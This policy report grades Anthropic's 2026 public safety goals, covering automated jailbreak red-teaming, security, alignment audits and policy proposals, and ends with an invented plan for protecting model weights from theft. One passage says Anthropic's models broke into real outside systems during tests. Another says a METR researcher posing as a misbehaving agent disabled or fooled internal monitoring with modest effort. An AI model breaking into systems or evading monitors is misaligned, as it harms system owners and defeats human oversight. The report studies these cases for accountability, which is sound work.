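| Propose ways to control the pace of AI | A published proposal, or reasons for not making one | 15 January 2027 | Set in October | Open |

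### Red-teaming, finished early

Anthropic reached its goal of automating red-teaming (attacks on its own defences) almost three months early. In 24 comparisons with the best human entry from a bounty, its automated system won 23 and tied one. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

The comparison was narrower than the goal, though. The goal covered filters for both chemical and biological weapons, but Anthropic reported results only for the biological ones. The comparison also used only the best entry on each question, not everything the participants found. If they had discovered 40 kinds of jailbreak and the system had found one excellent kind, the system could have won every comparison and still missed 39 weaknesses. Anthropic judged that the system's findings were also more substantial "in aggregate", the test it had set in February, but in October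 it had yet to publish the details.

An outsider could therefore have graded this goal only with access to both sets of jailbreaks. An evaluator could mix the two sets, remove the labels and score how much dangerous help each jailbreak gets out of the model. Anthropic never changed the goal's wording or date, and the result is probably a real success. But the company wanted the method partly to stay ahead of attackers working for states, and beating bounty hunters does not show that the method can do this. Anthropic's policy is to set new goals when it meets old ones, yet its October update included no harder goal for finding jailbreaks.

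### Security research, moved and then "broadly achieved"

One of the two security projects was a small-scale model of how Anthropic would work under extreme security, with isolated networks and tight physical controls. The first phase was an inventory of what this would require, with a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines. On 5 May, ten days before the inventory was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months so that the same people could work on the company-wide security improvements due in July 2027.

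This was slippage, but Anthropic chose it openly and gave a sensible reason. Outsiders can't tell whether the trade was worthwhile, because the July 2027 date stayed the same. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has since fixed more than 18,000 internal security issues. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were or how many remain.

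Anthropic also seems to have learned something about isolated networks. In May it doubted they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation slowed down work, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had completed the inventory and gone beyond it, but had put little effort into the physical controls and published no costs or timelines. "Broadly achieved" is a fair description of these results, but grading each part separately would be more useful because it would show readers which parts fell short.

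The other project was the prototype for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic finished it by the deadline and says that a related system, which signs all the text its models process internally, has already caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic has renamed the technique from "provable inference" to "inference verification" because it thinks formal proof is only one way to get enough assurance. That may be right, but the change also makes the goal easier to meet. An outsider could test the prototype by secretly swapping in a slightly altered model and counting how often the prototype detects the change.

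### The alignment goal, retired without a replacement

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's public description of how it wants its models to behave. Under the alignment goal, Anthropic would keep the constitution up to date, check a sample of its training data against it, and test whether models followed it. The tests would use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Anthropic would also try to refute its own arguments that its models were safe.

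Anthropic retired the whole goal on 19 October, 18 days after it was due. It reported that it had kept the constitution current and made interpretability a regular part of its tests, but had attacked its safety arguments less extensively than it had intended. It therefore missed part of the goal, although the archive lists the goal only as "retired".

Dropping the routine check on training data looks more like learning. The check found nothing that existing reviews had not already caught, and neither did a later repeat. But that result could mean either that the data are clean or that the check is weak. Anthropic could find out by planting some bad examples in the data and seeing how many the check catches. If it has done so, it has not published the result with the goal.

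Anthropic had already changed the wording in July. It originally promised to update the public constitution within 90 days of "relevant internal updates", but now counts the 90 days from when it starts using a model trained on the new text. If the company rewrote the constitution on 1 January and began using the model on 1 June, the deadline would be 1 April under the old wording and 30 August under the new. Anthropic logged the change as a clarification, and it may always have meant the later date, but the new wording allows a longer delay.

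Outsiders could have graded parts of this goal, since the constitution and many test results are public, but they could not have judged the checks on training data. Anthropic's failure to replace the goal is more worrying than its partial miss. Anthropic thinks its systems could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the beginning of 2027, and it expects to be carrying out systematic alignment audits by then, but it no longer has a dated goal for those audits. It says it is still working out which goals are most effective for alignment. That is fair, given how hard the problem is, but it could have set a date for finishing that work.

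### The policy goals

Anthropic's first policy goal was to publish ambitious proposals by 1 July, and it published its Advanced AI Framework on 10 June. The framework proposed letting governments block dangerous models and fine developers in proportion to their revenue, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Anyone can confirm that the document appeared on time, but whether it was ambitious is a matter of opinion, and Anthropic made that judgment itself. The proposals were also supposed to manage risks globally, while the newspaper thought the framework was aimed mainly at the US government.

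In July Anthropic said it would set another policy goal, but took more than three months to do so. The two new goals respond to changes at the company, where AI had begun to speed up research and outside evaluators had been allowed to start working in the offices.

Anthropic's goal due on 15 December is to propose how governments can support such evaluators. Amodei's essay of 30 November already calls for a law on them, so the company might be tempted to count the essay as its proposal. A grader should check whether the proposal answers the three questions Anthropic set itself: who pays the evaluators, what access they need, and how to protect their independence.

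Anthropic's January goal is to publish either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against publishing one. Either document would meet the goal, so it is almost impossible to fail. That is reasonable for work that might not produce results, but a reviewer should record the goal as a promise to make a decision.

A published proposal also doesn't show what a company asks for in private. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz quotes AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism that Anthropic had shared a draft bill with Congress that would override significant parts of state law and make it very hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled this better. A policy goal would be more informative if the company also had to publish the bills it drafts.

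### Whether public goals are weaker than commitments

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has replaced promises with plans. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he called the new safety policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" and pointed out that the roadmap is fully open to change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly describes the roadmap's goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals" that the company will grade openly.

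Anthropic defends its public goals as a "forcing function" inside the company. A big security project needs people from many departments and competes with work that brings in money. A public date gives them all a reason to put the project first. Anthropic says its earlier policy worked this way when the company built its current protections against weapons misuse. It also promises to try not to weaken a goal simply because the company has failed to meet it.

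The argument is plausible, because a goal that managers would meet anyway doesn't need publishing. But outsiders can't see what would have happened without the roadmap. The company also chooses when to put itself under this pressure. In May it decided not to set a dated goal for its data retention project because "other internal processes" would keep the work moving. Those processes may well have done so, but the public could no longer check.

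Commitments can also disappear. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before it trained models that needed the third. In May 2025 it released a model under the third level without having fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. The company said a 2024 revision had made the old promise outdated. That change was missing from its main version history but appeared in a marked-up copy on the same page.

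The strongest argument for commitments is that a law such as California's can enforce them, but the roadmap's goals probably remain voluntary because Anthropic handles such legal requirements in separate compliance documents. A government that wanted to make the goals binding would have to write the law so that a company couldn't leave its most demanding goals out of its compliance documents.

Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that early safety frameworks would inevitably be rough, and that critics should instead ask how often companies revise them and whether they settle the open questions. He later helped write Anthropic's policy, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Anthropic revises often, with 12 logged changes between April and October. It has made some progress on whether isolated networks are practical, but has not yet settled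 which alignment goals are worth setting.

### OpenAI's Superalignment plan

In July 2023, OpenAI set the much bolder goal of solving, within four years, the core technical problems of controlling AI far smarter than people. It promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that month to the work. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and its head of alignment, Jan Leike, led the project, which it called Superalignment.

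Both men left in May 2024, less than a year into the project, and OpenAI dissolved the team and spread its work among other research groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, reported that OpenAI never provided the promised 20 percent and repeatedly turned down requests for more.

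Nobody could say what would count as solving the core problems in OpenAI's plan, although it resembled a set of capability goals in naming a responsible party, a date and an input measure. It also had no intermediate goals that could have shown after six months that it was failing. The input measure was vague too. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and doubled its supply every year, the promised 20 units would fall from 20 percent of the total to 1.25 percent in four years. OpenAI published no regular account of what the team received, so the public learned about the shortfall from former staff and journalists. With quarterly figures from an auditor, the public would have known much sooner.

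### Other developers' dated goals

Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind currently appears to publish a list like Anthropic's. Google DeepMind said in May 2024 that it aimed to implement its first safety framework by early 2025, but that was one date for the entire framework. OpenAI has set target dates for capabilities. In October 2025, Sam Altman said the company wanted an AI research assistant at the level of an intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Since OpenAI can set dates for these capabilities, it could also set some for its safeguards.

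The deadlines in the Joint Commitment and OpenAI's promise to replace its encryption fill part of the gap. Neither gives a public date by which OpenAI or Google DeepMind expects to be able to detect, for example, an AI agent that is sabotaging its own research.

### Who should do the grading

A company can grade its own progress with little effort, and it knows more about its work than anyone else. Anthropic's policy requires a public risk report every three to six months, which must discuss missed goals and changes to the roadmap. All full-time staff can read the unredacted roadmap, so they could notice a generous grade, and they can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously. About once a year, an outside firm is supposed to check whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the results were good.

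A company can publish unfavourable findings about itself. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic disclosed in August that it had processed these exchanges over eleven months with its biological weapons filters switched off, and that it downgraded its February safety verdict. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of these reports but changed his mind in *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, because the company had revealed alarming things that it could have kept quiet. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. That review may catch errors but can hardly count as independent.

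Even the prospect of outside review can improve a developer's own checks. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, it found a fourth case in records the first search had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

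Outside reviewers can also disagree with a developer's assessment of itself. Anthropic argued in February that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR did not think the company's report adequately supported that conclusion (*Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). METR agreed with the August report that the risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said the public version understated how much AI progress had sped up.

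These reviews depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Its policy requires a full outside review only when the public report leaves out important information and Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research. If the company wrongly concludes that the model hasn't, no review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can also ask for a review, which is a useful safeguard as long as the trustees use it. The terms of a review can also be restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though it did neither.

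Reviewers without inside access have more freedom but see less. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes how SaferAI scored developers' published frameworks on 65 criteria. Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta in the first round, but Meta overtook it in the second. A company can raise its score by improving its documents, whether or not it has become safer. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), by contrast, one team assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month with the companies' participation. This makes the results easier to compare than those of four reviews by different auditors.

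Embedded evaluators work inside the company they evaluate. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can redact only limited material such as customer data and some details of model design, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman has said OpenAI will also adopt the approach.

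In an earlier trial of such access, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. Anthropic aims to monitor all its internal AI development by 1 January, and repeating this exercise would test that goal much better than a statement that the records are complete.

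Embedded evaluators may come to like their hosts, and a company can end a voluntary arrangement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, which helps keep it independent, but it still relies on developers for access and for free use of their models. A law that guaranteed access would make it easier for evaluators to publish an unwelcome grade.

Developers could also review each other, as NATO allies do. They have the expertise, and in August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's models. But a company can't safely show a rival its security plans, and two companies that grade each other may both be lenient. This kind of review suits governments' testing institutes better, because they have fewer commercial secrets.

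For most goals, the company should grade itself first, and an embedded evaluator should publish a second grade beside it. A public institute could then examine a few goals in depth, so nobody would have to check everything. The company would not know in advance which goals the institute would choose.

### Signs that a review is failing

One warning sign is a goal that the company changes after its deadline but before anyone has graded it. Small errors in the record are also worth watching for. For almost three months, Anthropic's roadmap gave the deadline for the security inventory as 15 September instead of 30 September. The error did no harm and the company corrected it itself, but a reviewer who compared successive versions would have caught it within days.

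A long run without a missed goal should also raise suspicion. Anthropic usually states how confident it is, such as "moderate confidence" for red-teaming. If that means a 70 percent chance, Anthropic should miss about three in ten such goals. Six closed goals are too few to draw a conclusion from, because if each had an 80 percent chance, the company would meet all six about a quarter of the time. It would meet all of 20 such goals only about 1 percent of the time, so a perfect record by then would suggest that the goals were too easy or the grading too lenient. Anthropic could make this check much more precise by giving percentages.

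Redactions are a bad sign when they cover what the reviewer and the company disagree about, as they partly did in the disagreement over the speed of Anthropic's research. Anthropic's policy asks outside reviewers to say whether a redaction matters to their disagreement, so readers at least know where to be careful.

Reviewers should also record each recommendation they make and what the company did about it. If the same criticism appears in three consecutive reports and the company has neither acted on it nor explained why not, somebody with authority over the company, such as its board or a regulator, has to require an answer, because more access for the reviewers will not help.

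## A worked plan for protecting model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights escapes the developer's filters, misuse monitoring and account bans. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) found that the thief would otherwise need only the model's architecture and the computing power to run it. The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and it may be possible to infer from them. Running the model then cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, while training Google's Gemini Ultra had reportedly cost nearly $200 million. Nobody can recall a stolen model, and at least one of the most capable models of its time had already leaked.

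Weights are easier to guard than most secrets because they are so large. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* points out that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, and that moving so much data unnoticed is difficult. Research ideas are much harder to contain, and RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* warns that a brief conversation can give some of them away. Rivals can also copy a model's skills through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. American agencies accused six Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). A plan for protecting weights therefore blocks one of several routes, but it is the route that gives a thief the complete model.

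### RAND's five security levels

The scale that developers and governments now use comes from the 2024 study. The study draws on interviews with 32 experts and lists 38 ways of stealing weights, including hacking, bribery and armed break-ins. The scale has five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | One of the measures it adds | Independent layers of defence |
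|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Controls on who can open sensitive files | Not specified |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept on servers, never on staff laptops | Not specified |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult | 2 |
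| 4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave | 4 |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights kept on a completely isolated network, except when serving customers | 8 |

RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Existing commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and some equipment needed for level 5 did not exist yet.

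The experts mostly agreed about the two lowest levels and disagreed about the highest. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The study offers its lists of measures as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime. If a capability goal were only "reach level 4", a developer and a reviewer would therefore be left to argue about whether the developer had met it.

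### Building level 5

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the highest level into a standard that developers can build to. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft assumes an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. It would put the weights in "enclaves", each inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection and a physical limit on how much data can leave. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites.

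Thiergart and colleagues concentrate on the measures that take longest to prepare, such as shielded buildings and chips with built-in security. They want developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to put level 5 into effect within six months of deciding to. They leave open whether a private company can ever vet its staff well enough without government help.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) concluded that level 5 data centres for running finished models could be built immediately with proven technology. That is a big change from 2024, but it covers a narrower task, because developers would still have to train their models elsewhere. The centres would have fixed software, few connections and little physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

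Governments have mostly been writing guidance. NIST's July 2026 draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, examines threats to AI data centres and gaps in their security, and gives basic recommendations. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on the 2024 study, calls for a national effort to reach the highest level. Nevo expects the necessary government work to take two to three years.

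The leading developers appear to be well short of level 5. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported security assessments that put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report. Neither company disputed the rating in the replies recorded in ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026). Anthropic said defending against states would take more investment and cooperation with government, and OpenAI said it used several layers of protection. If the assessments are right, both companies could probably stop ordinary criminals but not a capable foreign intelligence agency.

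### Why the weakest developer matters most

A simple calculation shows how much one badly protected developer matters to the whole group. Suppose that three developers each have a 2 percent chance of losing their weights in a given year and a fourth has a 20 percent chance. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The chance of at least one theft is 1 minus the chance that all four escape:

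1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.80) = 0.25

| Yearly risk at each developer | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|
| 2%, 2%, 2% and 20% | 25% |
| 1%, 1%, 1% and 20% | 22% |
| 2%, 2%, 2% and 5% | 11% |

Halving the risk at all three careful developers lowers the total annual risk of theft by only about 2 percentage points, while cutting the fourth developer's risk to 5 percent lowers it by 14. The remaining 11 percent a year is still high, because it means a 36 percent chance of at least one theft over four years.

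The calculation assumes that the risks are independent, meaning that a theft at one developer doesn't change the chance of a theft at another. In practice, all four might use the same faulty software, and a thief who found the fault could steal from several of them at once. This correlation would somewhat lower the chance of at least one theft, though never below 20 percent, and raise the chance of several thefts in the same year.

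A thief who found the fourth developer well defended might turn to the others. If that raised their risks from 2 to 4 percent each, the total risk would be 16 percent instead of 11. The group would still be much safer than before, so the plan should start with the weakest developer.

### The sample plan

This plan is invented for illustration, except where a source is named. It starts on 1 January 2027 and covers one state and four developers. Developers 1, 2 and 3 are at level 3, while Developer 4, a newer company, is at level 2.

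**Scenario.** In January 2029, one of the developers has a model that can do nearly all of its AI research without human help, and uses it only internally. A foreign intelligence agency recruits an engineer there, who spends months copying the 2 terabytes of weights in small pieces. Thiergart and colleagues likewise wrote their standard mainly for a developer close to automating its research. Some real developers expect such a model before 2029, so the plan also needs instructions in case one arrives early.

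**Requirement.** From 1 January 2029, every developer that has such a model must be able to protect its weights at level 4, which means against a routine operation by a leading intelligence agency. At least one site in the country must also be able to run the model at level 5. The plan does not require level 5 of developers because nobody has yet shown how to train a frontier model under those conditions.

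**Goals.** The state's testers have to be ready first, because Developer 4 cannot pass a test that nobody is able to run.

| Party | Goal | Due | Lead time | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Can run two attack tests at once | 30 June 2027 | 6 months | State |
| Developer 4 | Passes the level 3 test at every site that holds frontier weights | 30 September 2027 | 9 months | Developer 4, with security staff on loan from the state |
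| State | Can vet 300 developer staff a year, each within 60 days | 31 December 2027 | 12 months | State |
| Developers 1, 2, 3 and 4, each | Passes the level 4 test at every site that holds frontier weights | 30 September 2028 | 21 months | Each developer |
| State | Can run one frontier model at a level 5 site | 30 September 2028 | 21 months | State builds the site; developers pay rent |

The latest start date is 1 January 2027, which allows for a lead time of 21 months and a margin of three before 1 January 2029. The plan has no slack beyond that margin, so a developer that spends six months negotiating will probably be late. IFP, an American think tank, recommends something similar to the level 5 site. It proposes that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and try them out in a government facility.

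The developers pay for their own sites because they own the weights and would lose a lot if they were stolen. The state pays for vetting because vetting depends on intelligence files that no company can see. Developer 4 gets extra help because lowering its risk benefits everyone the most. Strict controls slow researchers down, so all four developers have the same level 4 deadline.

For the test, each developer stores a dummy file the size of a real model and protects it the same way. A team working for the state then tries to steal it. In the level 3 test, the team has 30 days and starts with an ordinary employee's login. In the level 4 test, it has 60 days, help from someone who works in the building, and software flaws that only the state's intelligence agency knows about. A developer passes if less than 1 percent of the file gets out and its staff report the attack within 24 hours of the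 first attempt to copy the file.

Passing the exercise once is weak evidence that the weights are secure. If the attacking team would succeed in one attempt out of five, the developer has an 80 percent chance of passing once and a 51 percent chance of passing three times in a row. A 60-day exercise also can't reproduce an operation that lasts for years. Inspectors should therefore check some of the defences directly, starting with the limit on outgoing data. If only 10 gigabytes a day can leave the site, copying out 2 terabytes would take 200 days, which gives the developer time to notice.

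Some experts in RAND's study thought such limits extremely useful, and others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. How practical a limit is depends largely on what the site is for. A site that sends customers a billion answers a day, at 2 kilobytes each, sends out 2 terabytes, the size of the whole model. A limit of 10 gigabytes would allow only five million answers. The limit is much more practical for a model that the developer uses only for its own research, as in the scenario.

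**Signposts.** Planners check three every quarter:

- A model completes half of an agreed set of month-long research projects without human help. Planners then recalculate every date within 30 days.
- A developer withdraws or misses a test. The state then has 60 days to agree on a remedy with it.
- Somebody publishes the weights of a model that appears to match the best protected one. The state's testing institute then compares the two within 14 days.

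An outside reviewer reports on 31 October each year. The first report is due in 2027, a month after Developer 4's first deadline. Each report gives every developer's result but not the method of attack, which would help a real thief.

### If a developer refuses

In March 2027 Developer 4 withdraws because the security work would delay its next model by four months. The easiest response, asking the other three to do more, would achieve very little, because even if they reduced their own risks to zero, the group would still face a 20 percent chance of theft every year.

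The state should use the 60 days to find out what Developer 4 objects to. It could lend more staff or allow more time to reach level 4, but it should not move the level 3 deadline, which covers the most urgent weakness.

If that fails, the state needs a way to apply pressure. RAND describes several approaches, including a government programme that approves developers for federal use, an industry body that certifies companies, and standards that the government enforces on high-risk developers. The first two work only if Developer 4 wants government contracts or a certificate. The plan should therefore end with an enforced standard that forbids companies from keeping a model above the danger threshold at a site that has not passed the test. Developer 4 could then stay out of the plan only by keeping its models below the threshold. Passing a law could take more than a year, so officials should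 have a draft ready before any developer refuses.

If the state has no such power, perhaps because Developer 4 is based abroad, it should assume that a theft is fairly likely and spend more on coping with one, for example by helping hospitals fix software faster and cloud companies recognise a stolen model. The reviewer must also keep Developer 4 in the calculation, because leaving it out would cut the reported risk from 25 percent to 6 percent without making anyone safer.

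### If the model arrives a year early

In November 2027 one of Developer 2's models completes half of the research projects, and by January 2028 its successor can do nearly all of the company's research. This timeline is plausible, since OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028. Developer 4 has just reached level 3, and the level 4 tests and the level 5 site are still nine months away.

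Setting earlier deadlines would not help much, because the lead times would stay the same. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in chips take years to develop and that nobody can add them at short notice. The plan therefore needs an interim rule that developers can apply with what they already have. Until Developer 2 passes the level 4 test, it must keep the model at one site with no internet connection, give no more than 20 people access to the weights, and not use the model to build a successor. The same rule applies to any other developer that reaches this point.

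The limit of 20 people would be controversial. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The limit is easier to defend as a temporary measure, because a developer can shorten an access list in days but may need years to replace its hardware.

Anthropic has taken smaller steps of this kind. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company now trains sensitive models on isolated groups of computers, and it postponed the first stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Six weeks is less than a sixth of the nine months in this example. Developer 2 would be under great pressure to break the rule, so the state should have inspectors on site from the first day.

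The state could shorten the wait by opening part of the level 5 site early for a few users. Because such a site runs fixed software, Developer 2 would have to stop modifying the model before moving it there. At the next review, the other developers should not get a failing grade for work that is still on schedule. The planners' forecast was wrong, and they should find out why before setting the next date.

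### If somebody publishes an equally capable model

In June 2029 a foreign developer publishes the weights of a model that seems as good at AI research as the best of the protected models. RAND says that once a model is public, securing particular copies of it no longer has any value. Securing a secret model is also largely pointless if an equally dangerous one is free to download.

The testing institute first has to check that the two models perform similarly on the research projects, because similar scores on general benchmarks could hide a large difference in the skill that matters. It should also check whether the published model is a stolen copy. If it is, one of the four developers has had its weights stolen without noticing, and the security tests have missed something important.

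If the match is real and the model is not a copy, the state should lift the level 4 requirement for models of that ability and raise the danger threshold. It should spend the savings on defences against misuse of the public model, such as faster software repairs. But it should keep the secure sites, the vetted staff and the attack team, because the next model may be well ahead of anything public. This is easier because the plan sets its goals for sites rather than for a particular model.

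How much to spend on protecting model weights depends on how long a developer's lead lasts. If public models catch up after six months, a thief with a 20 percent chance of success in a year has about an 11 percent chance of succeeding before then. Six months still gives defenders time for repairs. If the lead shrank to two or three weeks, level 4 security would hardly be worth its cost for preventing misuse, and the state should spend most of the money on defence instead.
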